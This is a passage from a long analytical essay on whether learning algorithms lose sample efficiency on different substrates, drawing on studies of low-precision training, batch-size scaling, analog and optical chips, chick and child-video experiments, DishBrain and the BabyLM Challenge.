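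The protected layers were necessary. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of their 8-billion-parameter model into 4-bit, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens, meaning the loss went up instead of down. A small model trained for a short time had previously worked without any protected layers. They also found that weaker recipes often looked better than stronger ones at first, and that the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. A quick experiment could therefore mislead anyone testing the loose claim, since a copied algorithm could learn normally on a new medium for a long time and then fail.

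Still, some training runs fail on unusual hardware for other reasons. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 4-bit run that began to diverge after 16 trillion tokens and still diverged after a switch to 16-bit. In trial switches at 5 and 10 trillion tokens, training on 74 billion more tokens in 16-bit gave a loss only about a third of a percent lower than continuing in 4-bit. That difference measures how much 4-bit arithmetic was raising the loss at that point in training, but excludes any lasting effect of the 4-bit training before the switch.

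### Lost parameters or lost data

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and extended the usual formula to cover precision:

loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_k/γ_k))

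The first term is the loss from having too few parameters, the second is the loss from having too little data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. P_w is the number of bits for each weight, P_a the number for the signals passing between layers, and P_k the number for the model's stored record of earlier tokens. Each γ measures how sensitive that part of the model is to rounding. With plenty of bits, every bracket is close to 1 and N_eff is close to N. Reducing the number of bits shrinks the brackets, so the model behaves as if it had fewer parameters.

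The formula can be used to calculate how much extra data would compensate for coarser numbers. For a model with 220 million parameters trained on 13 billion tokens, the constants that Kumar and colleagues published (including a small shift they add to each exponent) give a parameter term of 0.31, a data term of 0.17 and an E of 2.76. In the table, all three precisions fall together.

| Bits | Parameters effectively left | Extra loss | Data needed to cancel it |
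|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 0.001 | 1% more |
| 8 | 83% | 0.03 | 48% more |
| 6 | 61% | 0.09 | 4 times as much |
| 4 | 19% | 0.40 | No amount is enough |

The last row follows because unlimited data would remove only the data term of 0.17, which is less than the 0.40 that rounding adds. Sample efficiency can therefore fall gradually as a medium gets coarser and then drop to zero, when no amount of data will reach a given target, as happened with the noisy learner with one weight.

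These numbers aren't a guide to other systems. Kumar and colleagues emphasize the trend over the constants, which they fitted to models of up to 220 million parameters using a simple kind of integer rounding. They concluded that 7 or 8 bits made the best use of a fixed amount of computation. *QuEST* (2025) used a better rounding method and lowered the optimum to about 4 bits. It also trained stable models with only 1 bit for each weight and signal. So the damage from using fewer bits depends partly on the rounding method.

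Researchers also disagree about the form of the law. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still treats low precision like having fewer parameters. But *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that Kumar's formula fits poorly for floating-point numbers, which engineers normally use in training. In that study, adding data to a low-precision run eventually made the model worse.

It matters for sample efficiency whether low precision acts like a loss of parameters or a loss of data. Kumar and colleagues tested a formula for each on runs held out from the fit. The formula with fewer effective parameters explained 82 percent of the variation in loss, the one with less effective data explained 74 percent, and one with both explained 84 percent. They preferred the first partly because it was simpler. But they rounded numbers only in the forward pass, which makes the prediction, and left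 the backward pass, which calculates the updates, at high precision.

In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) give a formula in which a coarse forward pass multiplies the number of parameters by an efficiency between 0 and 1, and a coarse backward pass does the same to the amount of data. If the data efficiency were 0.8, the model would need 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as many tokens. They link the data efficiency to bias in the calculated updates, such as the change of 0.2 that always rounds to 0.

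A chip that stores what the learner knows more coarsely than tissue does may resemble a smaller brain, while a chip that calculates updates to that knowledge less accurately will probably need more experience to learn. An engineer who wants to preserve a brain's sample efficiency should therefore worry most about systematic errors in the updates.

Kumar and colleagues also rounded models' weights after training, which is more like moving an adult's memories to a new medium than raising a child in it. Rounding did more damage to models trained on more data, and past some point extra training made the rounded model worse. They tentatively suggest that longer training stores more information in each weight. Models trained at low precision suffered less from later rounding because they had already adapted to it.

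### Analog, optical and brain-inspired chips

A 4-bit chip is still digital and makes the same errors whenever it starts from the same random numbers. Analog devices are closer to nerve tissue because no two are quite alike, though the networks researchers have trained on them are tiny compared with language models.

In 2022 Benjamin Cramer and colleagues trained networks on BrainScaleS-2, a chip with 512 analog circuits that imitate neurons and communicate in spikes. One network recognised shrunken images of handwritten digits with about 97 percent accuracy, close to that of a software version. Manufacturing variation made the circuits differ from one another, so the researchers trained the network "in the loop". The chip processed each batch of images, and an ordinary computer read out its activity, calculated the updates and sent new weights back. Because the measured activity reflected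 the differences between circuits, learning corrected for them.

Logan Wright, Tatsuhiro Onodera and colleagues had used a similar method that year on more unusual machines, including one that passed laser pulses through a crystal to tell spoken vowels apart. When they trained this system entirely in simulation and then moved the settings to the real optics, it got about 40 percent right. When they used the real optics to make the predictions during training and a digital model only for the updates, accuracy rose to 93 percent. The simulation was good enough to show which way each setting should move, but its small errors built up when it replaced the whole device.

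Sunil Pai and colleagues went further in 2023 by using light to measure the updates as well. They sent light forwards and then backwards through a small network on a silicon chip, and used the interference between the two to work out how to adjust each component. The measurements included the effects of the chip's own imperfections. The network had three layers with four optical channels each, and learned to classify points in simple two-dimensional patterns with over 94 percent accuracy, comparable to a digital simulation.

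In both these experiments and Kumar's results, a learner can usually adapt to an unusual medium if it learns there, but a model trained elsewhere may do badly when moved there. One would expect the same of Hinton's mortal machines, because their weights suit only their own components.

But these experiments are weak evidence about data needs, because they mainly compare accuracy at the end of training, and two learners can reach the same accuracy after very different numbers of examples. The tasks are also easy enough that a device could waste much of its data and still succeed. In the first two experiments, an ordinary computer calculated the updates, so only part of the learning algorithm ran on the unusual hardware.

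Together with the 4-bit results, these devices make it reasonable to expect learning to survive a moderate change of medium, usually with some correction and sometimes with slightly more data. But none of them is a brain. Engineers took gradient descent, which they understood and already had working on digital computers, and moved it to less familiar hardware. When something broke, they could compare it step by step with a working original. Someone moving the brain's algorithm to a chip would not have a complete description of the original, and might not know which part to protect the way NVIDIA protected its last few layers.

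### How many examples to process at once

Hardware can also affect data needs through the batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each update. A cluster of thousands of chips works fastest when each chip handles different examples at the same time, so engineers with big clusters prefer big batches. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with about 6 million tokens per update, so the run included only about 1.7 million updates. A brain can't process separate examples in parallel like this because it has one stream of experience.

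Big batches help because a single example gives only a noisy estimate of how the weights should change. Suppose the best change to some weight is 1 unit, and the changes computed from individual examples vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The average of 100 examples has a typical error of 10/√100, or 1, which is as large as the change itself. The average of 900 examples has a typical error of a third. Each added example reduces the error by less than the one before, and by the thousandth the reduction is very small.

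McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a relation between the number of updates, S, and the number of examples processed, E, that a network needs to reach a given level of performance:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of updates needed with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with tiny ones. They call the ratio E_min/S_min the critical batch size, B_crit. Since E equals the batch size B times S, a little algebra gives

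E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

| Batch size | Examples needed | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| 9 times critical | 10 × minimum | 1.11 × minimum |

Training at nine times the critical batch size takes five times as many examples as training at the critical size, but reduces the number of updates by less than half.

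They tested the relation on image recognition, language and games, tuning the step size separately for each batch size, and it fitted most runs well. The critical batch size averaged about 200 images for handwritten digits, 15,000 for ImageNet photographs and 100,000 tokens for a language model. They estimated it at over 8 million frames for the complex video game Dota 2. The critical batch size also grew during training, often by a factor of ten or more, because models learn the easy patterns first and later ones are harder to distinguish from noise.

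The derivation rests on what they call "many unfounded assumptions", including that the best step for the next update is also best in the long run. The formula also counts every example processed, including repeats. In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained an image network with all 50,000 training images in every update. Training took 3,000 updates instead of the usual 117,000 and processed about ten times as many images in total, but it required no new ones. The formula therefore describes sample efficiency only when the learner sees each example once, as language models mostly do.

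The formula helps explain how the brain learns so quickly at a batch size of 1, which a commenter under *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* found mysterious. The smallest batches waste the least data. They require many updates, but a brain has time for them. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that updated once a second for that long would make about 600 times as many updates as NVIDIA's run.

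Tiny batches seem to work for language models as well. In 2025 Martin Marek and colleagues trained language models with batches of a single sequence of text, an approach many engineers had believed was unstable. They found that, with one setting changed, training was stable and used computation at least as efficiently as training with larger batches.

Adam, the usual method for choosing step sizes, keeps a fading record of how large recent updates have been. Suppose the record keeps 95 percent of its old value at each update. The old value then loses half its weight in about 14 updates, or about 7,000 sequences if each batch has 512. With a batch size of 1, the same setting halves the weight after only 14 sequences. To stretch that back to 7,000, the record has to keep about 99.99 percent at each update. An engineer who copied the 0.95 setting would have changed how the learner behaves, and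 might wrongly conclude that it can't learn from one example at a time.

This explains little of the gap between people and language models. According to the formula, a network trained at its critical batch size would save only half its data by switching to tiny batches. For a network to need 150,000 times as much data as it would with tiny batches, engineers would have to use batches about 150,000 times the critical size, which they have no reason to do.

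### Ten copies of one learner

Byrnes and the pseudonymous writer Gwern also discussed batch size in the comments on Byrnes's 2021 post. Gwern objected that Byrnes focused too much on how fast one brain-like system could run. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero trained in hours because a great many copies played in parallel at a moderate speed. Gwern cited the work on noisy updates and expected that a system learning many hard tasks at once could make use of very large batches.

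Byrnes restated this as a thought experiment. Engineers make ten copies of a model like an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a baking show, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Can the engineers then combine everything the copies have learned into one model that is no worse than if it had done all ten things in turn? Byrnes thought that a machine-learning engineer would say yes, obviously, and that a biologist would say no. He himself was cautiously hopeful, if the topics were different enough and the copies merged and split again often enough.

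Gwern argued that more observations can hardly hurt. Someone facing a deadly maze would be glad to watch as many other people as possible run through it first. Byrnes still wondered how far parallel learning could reduce thirty years of experience, whether to fifteen years, five, or two.

The formula gives a rough answer if a brain-like learner follows it and the copies merge after every update, so that ten copies amount to a batch of ten. If one learner needs 30 years, k copies need 30 × (1 + c/k)/(1 + c) years, where c is the critical batch size measured in copies.

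| Critical size, in copies | Years with ten copies | Total experience of all ten | Years with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 | 165 years | 15 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 55 years | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 33 years | 0.3 |

Even with unlimited copies, reducing the time to fifteen years requires a critical size of at least 1, five years requires 5, and two years requires 14. Nobody knows the critical size for a brain. The values for artificial networks suggest that it could be large, but those networks use gradient descent, and Byrnes assumes that the brain uses something very different. In every row, parallel learning takes less time but more data. If the critical size is 1, the ten copies need five and a half times as much experience in total as a single learner would.

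Merging copies after every update is also much easier than merging them after an hour, because by then each copy has changed in its own way. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested less frequent merging with language models. Eight copies trained separately for hundreds of updates at a time, then a central program combined their changes and sent each copy the new model. The result was as good as when the copies shared every update, and the method also worked well when the copies trained on different kinds of text. So the engineer's answer holds for at least one kind of network when the copies are separated for moderate periods.

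A brain-like learner might still benefit less from parallel copies at the start. In McCandlish and colleagues' experiments, the critical batch size was smallest early in training, when even a small batch gives a clear enough indication of what to change. If the same is true of a brain-like system, ten newborn copies would mostly learn the same first lessons, and it would make sense to raise one copy first and split it later, perhaps at about the age of Byrnes's eight-year-old.

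## What happens when animals, children and networks get the same data

Engineers can run almost the same algorithm on two kinds of chip, but nobody can run a chick's learning algorithm on a chip. Researchers can instead give a network roughly the same data an animal or a child gets and compare how much each learns. The algorithm, the starting state and the substrate still differ in these comparisons.

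We learn more from a test like this when the network succeeds than when it fails. If a network learns as much as a chick from the same sights, then running on silicon doesn't prevent a system from learning that task from that data, even if the network and the chick learn in completely different ways. If the network learns less, the cause could be its algorithm, its starting state or the chip, and we can't tell which from this test.

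Researchers can learn more about the effect of the substrate by comparing networks with each other than by comparing a network with an animal. Suppose, to invent some scores, that a chick gets 80 percent on a test, one network gets 60 percent, and another network, given the same images and run on the same chip, gets 78 percent. Most of the first network's shortfall must then come from something other than silicon.

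The comparison also depends on whether "the same data" means the same surroundings, the same number of images or words, or the same signals arriving at the eye. The experiments so far mostly match the surroundings or the number of words.

### Chicks raised with one object

Chicks can walk and make choices almost as soon as they hatch, so a researcher can control everything a chick has seen and still test what it knows. In 2013 Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the screens showed only one object, a computer-drawn shape turning through 60 degrees.

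Chicks become attached to what they see early in life. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar shape on one screen, often from a new angle, and an unfamiliar shape on the other. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar shape. The chicks did well on all 11 new ranges of angles. The task is hard because turning one of these shapes can change its image more than swapping it for the other shape.

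For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine. A virtual chick moved around in it while a camera on its head recorded 80,000 small images for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised real chicks. The researchers then trained vision transformers (transformers that process images).

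The training used no labels. It made the network's internal descriptions of images more alike if the images came from the same 300 milliseconds, and less alike if they came from further apart in time. An animal usually sees the same thing it saw a third of a second ago, so this teaches the network to treat different views of an object as one object.

The networks matched or outperformed the chicks. They improved steadily as the number of images rose from zero to 1,250, 10,000 and 80,000, and bigger networks didn't need more images than smaller ones. Pandey and colleagues concluded that these networks are no more "data hungry" than newborn visual systems.

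Whether the network really used as little data as the chick depends on how one counts. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick learns from a new image every tenth of a second and is awake half the time, which gives about 430,000 images in its first day. Extending their estimate to a week gives this comparison:

| | Chick, first week | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered by the images | 84 waking hours | 2.2 hours |
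| Different images | About 3 million | 80,000 |
| Images processed, with repeats | About 3 million, plus any replay | 8 million |

The network had about a 38th as many different images as the chick, but it went through them 100 times. Many of the chick's images must have been nearly identical, since it spent the week in a bare chamber with one object. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the surroundings but not the number of images. So the experiment is good evidence that the chamber offers enough data for a network, but it can't show which learner is more sample-efficient.

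How the researchers tested the network is a bigger problem. It couldn't walk towards a screen, so they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations, using 11,000 labelled images. In the main test, these images showed both shapes from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, and the classifier then had to identify the shapes from the twelfth. A chick had seen only one shape from one range, without any labels.

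Pandey and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they trained the classifier on only one range of angles and tested it on the other 11. The networks still performed about as well as the chicks, though the classifier still had labelled pictures of both shapes. Finally, they removed the labels, trained the network to reconstruct pictures of the familiar shape, and checked whether it made smaller errors on new views of that shape than on the unfamiliar one. It did so in 62.1 percent of 576 tests, where guessing would give 50 percent. That is clearly better than chance, but it is much weaker evidence that the network kept up with the chicks.

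The test may have been unfair to the chicks too. A chick that recognises its object perfectly may still go to inspect the new one, which counts as an error. Curiosity doesn't affect a classifier, so its output may show more of what the network has learned than a chick's movements show of what the chick has learned.

Unlike the network, a real chick also chooses where to look. The virtual chick walked to random destinations while the program kept the shape in the centre of its view, and the program then turned its head in all directions for 9.5 seconds. The network therefore received varied views without having to find them. Pandey and colleagues list this passive training as a limitation. It may have helped the network, because a real chick might have missed some of these views, or held it back, because a real chick might have found more useful ones.

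The comparison between kinds of network is easier to interpret. A convolutional network, with its built-in assumption about similarity, did 7.3 percent better than the main transformer and 19.6 percent better than another transformer that learned by filling in hidden parts of a video. All three ran on ordinary chips and trained on images from the same virtual chambers. So a network's design and training can considerably affect what it learns from one object, and a modest gap between a network and a chick would be no reason to think silicon was the cause.

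### Practice before birth

Even a chick that hatches in the dark has had some practice, from waves of activity in its retinas before hatching. The networks in the chick experiment had no such practice. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, tested what a network could learn from such waves. They simulated up to 160,000 frames of the waves, using settings based on chick retinas, and again trained transformers to give similar descriptions to frames close together in time.

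Three features of newborn visual systems appeared during training:

- Early layers became sensitive to edges, giving similar descriptions to lines at similar angles.
- Later layers began to group objects by shape, where untrained networks had grouped them by colour.
- Units in later layers came to respond to larger areas of the image.

None of this happened when the researchers scrambled the order of the frames, so the smooth movement of the waves was essential.

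Pandey and colleagues infer that genes may not need a central role in organising the visual system, which is reasonable as a claim about what is possible. Their inference that brains and transformers "learn in common ways" is weaker, because different learning rules can find the same structure in the same data. For example, their paper cites a 2008 study in which Albert and colleagues obtained edge-like features from simulated waves using independent component analysis, a statistical method very different from a transformer.

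The experiment measured how the networks were organised, not how fast they learned. A network could develop a chick-like visual system and still need far more data than a chick to recognise anything. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a prenatal phase might help close the gap between people and machines, but they call this speculation. One could test it by training some networks on waves and then on ordinary video, training others on the video alone, and comparing how much video each group needs.

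Byrnes's earlier objection, that such waves carry too little information to explain much, suggests that the saving should be small. The 160,000 frames of simulated waves have 64 × 64 pixels each, or about 655 million pixels in total. If each pixel is either on or off, the frames contain at most 655 million bits, about what a human eye sends to the brain in a minute. The real information content is much lower, because neighbouring pixels in a smooth wave tend to have the same value.

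The study's result is compatible with this objection. The fact that nearby points tend to be active together is a small amount of information. It may be enough to organise the first few layers of a visual system, but it includes nothing about keys, dogs or verbs. Byrnes also pointed out that newborns don't have language or object permanence (the knowledge that hidden things still exist), so they presumably build these mostly from real experience after birth.

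### Neurons that play Pong

The experiment people are most likely to cite in favor of living tissue uses neurons in a dish. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connects cultures of human or mouse neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. The paper reports apparent learning within five minutes of play, but not in control conditions.

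Each culture has about a million cells on a chip covered in electrodes. Eight electrodes signal the ball's position. Which electrode is used indicates the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, indicates its distance. Activity in certain areas of the culture moves the paddle up, and activity in other areas moves it down.

When the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes deliver the same brief burst to the culture. When it misses, the culture gets four seconds of random pulses and then a four-second pause. These signals take the place of an ordinary reward. The design is based on active inference, the theory that neurons tend to change in ways that make their input more predictable.

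In 2023, Fuat Balcı and colleagues responded to the word "sentience" in the title, disputing the claims of intelligence and sentience, and Kagan and colleagues replied. The dispute has little bearing on sample efficiency, since a learner needn't be sentient to learn quickly.

*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024) then compared DishBrain with three standard programs that learn from reward, DQN, A2C and PPO. The biological data came from 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells. A culture played about 70 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the researchers gave each program 70 rallies too, and trained 150 separate copies of each. The journal version, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), reports the same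 comparison and adds an analysis of how connections between the cells change during play.

In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture averaged more hits per rally than each of the three programs. Only the cultures' average rose significantly during the session. This was true whether the programs received a picture of the game, the positions of the ball and paddle, or the position of the ball alone.

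The cultures' lead was less consistent on other measures, and the human cells started badly. In the first five minutes, A2C and PPO got more hits than the human cells when the algorithms received the positions of both the ball and the paddle. Every other group also had more long rallies (three or more hits in a row) than the human cells, with either kind of position input. In the last 15 minutes, A2C still had more long rallies than the human cells when it received only the ball's position.

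The slow start makes one of the headline results look better than it is. The human cells had the largest relative improvement between the two periods, but the same gain is a larger percentage for a player who starts lower. If two hypothetical players each gain 0.3 hits per rally, the one who starts at 0.5 improves by 60 percent and the one who starts at 1 improves by 30 percent. The cultures' higher average at the end is better evidence because a low start doesn't inflate it.

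The number of sessions also overstates how much independent evidence there is. The 284 sessions came from only 24 cultures, an average of about 12 each, and sessions from the same culture are likely to resemble each other. Any learning that lasted from one session to the next would also give a culture more than 70 rallies of experience, whereas each copy of a program started afresh.

### Did the programs get a fair game?

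A fair comparison would give the programs information as useful as the cultures' input. The journal version describes that input as the ball's position relative to the paddle. With that information, Pong has a very short solution, which is to move up if the ball is above the paddle and down if it is below.

In the version with only the ball's position, the program didn't receive the position of its own paddle. If the ball is at height 20, the paddle should move up from height 10 but down from height 30, and the input is the same in both cases. In the version with both positions, the input was the difference between the two latest readings, which showed how the ball and paddle were moving but not where they were. A ball that had risen from 10 to 12 gave the same input as one that had risen from 30 to 32.

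The picture version also used the difference between the two latest frames, and Khajehnejad and colleagues report that this noticeably worsened all three programs' performance. They sensibly added the position inputs to check whether large images were slowing the programs down. But if the paper's descriptions are complete, all three versions handicapped the programs in ways unrelated to silicon.

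The cultures and the programs also got different data, even though they played the same number of rallies. After each miss, a culture got eight seconds of random pulses and rest, so 70 misses took up more than nine of the 20 minutes. The random pulses are part of how the culture is supposed to learn, and the programs got a reward signal instead.

The choice of programs also matters. DQN, A2C and PPO are well known, but researchers didn't design them to learn a game in 70 rallies. Khajehnejad and colleagues write that DQN in particular is known for poor sample efficiency. They leave for future work any comparison with model-based programs, which learn to predict the game and plan ahead. When they adjusted several of the programs' settings, the overall result stayed the same. With picture input, all three programs eventually overtook the cultures, but only after tens of thousands of rallies,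 hundreds of times as many as the cultures had.

The most useful comparison for the question of substrate was with a program based on active inference that also learned from what would have happened if it had acted differently. Khajehnejad and colleagues found that it learned faster than the standard programs, although its performance depended heavily on its settings. It ran on an ordinary computer, so the standard programs learned more slowly at least partly because of their algorithms.

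The journal version nonetheless raises the possibility that matching biology will require a change in "the underlying substrate on which the algorithm is run". The experiment supports this no better than the simpler explanation that DQN, A2C and PPO are slow learners with poor inputs. Several of the researchers, including Kagan, work for Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company that developed DishBrain and has a commercial interest in computing with living neurons. Their data are public and shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, but an independent group should repeat the comparison with stronger programs.

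A better test of the substrate would give a digital simulation of spiking neurons the same eight inputs, the same random pulses after a miss and the same 20 minutes as the cultures. If the simulation learned as fast as the cultures, there would be no advantage of living tissue to explain. If it learned more slowly, researchers could add biological details one at a time to see which ones eliminated the difference.

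### Video from a child's head

Researchers can't raise a child in a box with one object, but they can record what a child sees. The main collections come from head-mounted cameras worn by young children. One of them, SAYCam, has about 400 hours from three children, whose families recorded roughly two hours a week. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, a 2025 study of how networks link words to things, uses one of these children's recordings and reports that they total 194 hours. A newer collection, BabyView, has more than 800 hours. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from such video, describes BabyView as the largest collection of its kind.

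These are small samples of a childhood. A child who is awake for 10 hours a day has been awake for about 9,000 hours by the age of two and a half, so even the whole of BabyView is less than a tenth of one toddler's experience. A network that does badly when trained on it might have done well with as much data as the toddler gets.

In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks without labels on about 200 hours of one child's video. On average, the best of these networks reached about 70 percent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. That figure compares one network with another. The child was never tested, and a toddler would find many of the tasks easy.

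Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, also in 2024, tested whether a network could learn what words refer to from 61 hours of the same child's video and about 37,500 transcribed utterances. They trained the network to match each utterance to what the child was seeing at the time. When it had to choose which of four pictures from the child's recordings went with a word, it was right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. With pictures of unfamiliar examples on plain backgrounds, accuracy fell to about 35 percent.

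A network can learn some word meanings from a tiny part of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of grammar or objects. It still falls far short of a two-year-old, who can recognise a new ball in a shop. *EgoBabyVLM* also notes that questions remain about how robust and general this kind of learning is.

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network that comes much closer to human ability, though on a different set of tasks. They used 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children, or about three months of waking life. The network gets one frame and only 10 percent of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network can use the few visible patches of the later one to infer how things have moved.

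The researchers extract information from the trained network by changing its input slightly and seeing how its prediction changes. To find the outline of a cup, they move one small patch of the cup and have the network predict the whole picture. The parts that move with the patch in the prediction belong to the cup. By combining such steps, they can also estimate depth and motion without any labelled examples.

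The network scored over 90 percent at judging which of two points was farther away. It was competitive with systems trained on labelled data at tracking motion, and with some such systems, but not the best one, at outlining objects. It scored close to 100 percent on most categories of a new test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or supports things.

Aw and colleagues then used only 132 hours of video from one child, about 1.5 percent of a two-and-a-half-year-old's waking life. The results were similar on most tasks. They were similar again when the network went through that child's video once, in the order the child had lived it, with some shuffling within periods of up to a day. The single pass matters because one of the main reservations about the chick experiment was that its network went through the data 100 times.

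No one has directly compared the network with children. Aw and colleagues explain that few tests suit both children and models, and that people would score almost perfectly on these everyday tasks, so they compared the network with systems trained on labelled data instead. The network also doesn't learn the names of things. It sees only two frames at a time, so nobody could test whether it still represents a toy after a blanket covers it.

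The procedures for extracting answers from the network also count as part of its starting state, because people wrote them. When the researchers instead used a generic method of comparing image features, the same trained network performed only about as well as the leading systems trained on unlabelled data. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution might have wired equivalent procedures into the brain, and that these procedures would be short enough to fit in a genome. That is plausible, but the researchers haven't shown that babies have such procedures.

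As with the chicks, the comparisons between networks are the most informative. When Aw and colleagues used the same video to train versions of their network that hid equal parts of both frames, those versions did substantially worse. V-JEPA2, a leading video system, came close to 100 percent on most of the physical tests after its usual training but not after training on BabyView. For these tasks, a better training method and a better way of querying the networks removed much of the shortfall seen in earlier networks trained on infants' video, so that shortfall need not mean that chips lack something brains have.

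### Language from 100 million words

For language, the most systematic test is the BabyLM Challenge, whose rules Warstadt and colleagues set. It has run every year since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in one track, or 10 million in another. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the current rules allow up to 10 passes through the text and don't limit computation. A model in the larger track can therefore process up to a billion words, counting repeats.

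The organisers want to find out which parts of a child's situation make learning efficient, and to build better small models. But the task resembles a childhood mainly in the number of words, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which describes an entry in the 10-million-word track, points out that the task doesn't require a complete simulation of a child.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys on the table are mine" and "The keys on the table is mine". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. In the 2024 round, Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel's winning model, GPT-BERT, got about 86 percent right after training on 100 million words. Individual adults agree with the official answers about 89 percent of the time.

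That is a remarkable result given how much text commercial models use. For this kind of grammatical judgement, a network can come close to adult performance with a child's number of words, so the gap of 150,000 times or more doesn't apply to every part of language. In the first round, the best entries had even beaten leading language models trained on trillions of words on several measures. (Some of the tests allow further training on labelled examples, which no child gets.)

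EWoK tests a model's knowledge of the world by checking whether it can tell which of two sentences fits a simple situation, such as who is to the left of whom after someone turns round. GPT-BERT scored about 58 percent, compared with 50 for guessing and about 95 for people. The model has only read about people turning round, which a child has spent years watching. This seems to support Knoche's view that the senses supply much of what the word count leaves out.

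Adding pictures hasn't helped so far, although it should if this is true. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the latest round, no entry that used images as well as text has beaten the organisers' own baseline models. Entries that learned by interacting with another model haven't beaten the ordinary text-only entries either. The organisers have now merged the image and interaction tracks into the main ones.

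One such attempt, *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), trained models on dialogue and then rewarded them for good replies. The best scored 56 percent on BLiMP, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. They did improve at tracking objects through a story, from 28 to 36 percent.

This is evidence against the idea that adding images or conversation of any kind will make a network learn as efficiently as a child. It is weaker evidence against the importance of sensory experience in general, because captioned photographs and a chatbot's replies are poor substitutes for living in a house and talking with a parent. The teams may also not have found the right way to combine the two kinds of data. Networks trained on infants' video also had disappointing results until someone changed the training method.

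Most of what has helped is engineering. GPT-BERT combined two ways of learning from text, predicting the next word and filling in hidden words. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track adjusted which words it hid as training went on. More passes through the text also helped in the first round, while presenting easy material before hard material, as parents might, generally helped less. *The BabyLM Challenge*, an article in The Transmitter by a participant in the 2024 round, is somewhat more favourable to imitating children. It reports that some inspiration from how people acquire language can help, as can recombining the available text in new ways.

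These models all ran on similar hardware with the same word limit, so their scores differ because of their algorithms, starting states and choice of text. That makes BabyLM a good way to find out how much algorithms could improve. No entry has used a brain's algorithm, so BabyLM can't show whether one would do better still on a chip.

The organisers test whether models learn in a human way, as well as how much they learn. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes two such tests in the 2026 round. One compares the words to which a model assigns low probability with the words that slow readers down. The other tracks how well a model predicts each word during training and compares this with the age at which children learn the word.

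The second test could be especially useful, since Frank found that children's word learning accelerates much more than GPT-2's, but it needs work. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* found that the 2025 version calculated each model's score from only one to five words, because the learning curves for the rest didn't meet a condition in the software.

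## How far size and computation can replace data

The human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, and the language model Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. Knoche thinks this difference helps explain why people need so little data. A lifespan limits how much an animal can experience, but evolution could keep adding synapses as long as the body could feed them. Engineers had plenty of text, but computation was expensive, so they trained smaller networks on far more data. If he is right, the brain could learn from little data without a better learning rule than gradient descent. Byrnes concedes that this explanation "hangs together" but doesn't believe it.

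A brain might also learn more from each experience by going over it again in memory or imagination. Engineers can test both ideas on artificial networks by making them bigger or having them do more processing on the same data.

### A brain-sized network

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law for language models. It has the same form as the one Kumar and colleagues later extended to cover rounding:

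loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original constants fitted Hoffmann's results poorly, partly because his group's fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered data from 240 training runs from a published graph and refitted the constants, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

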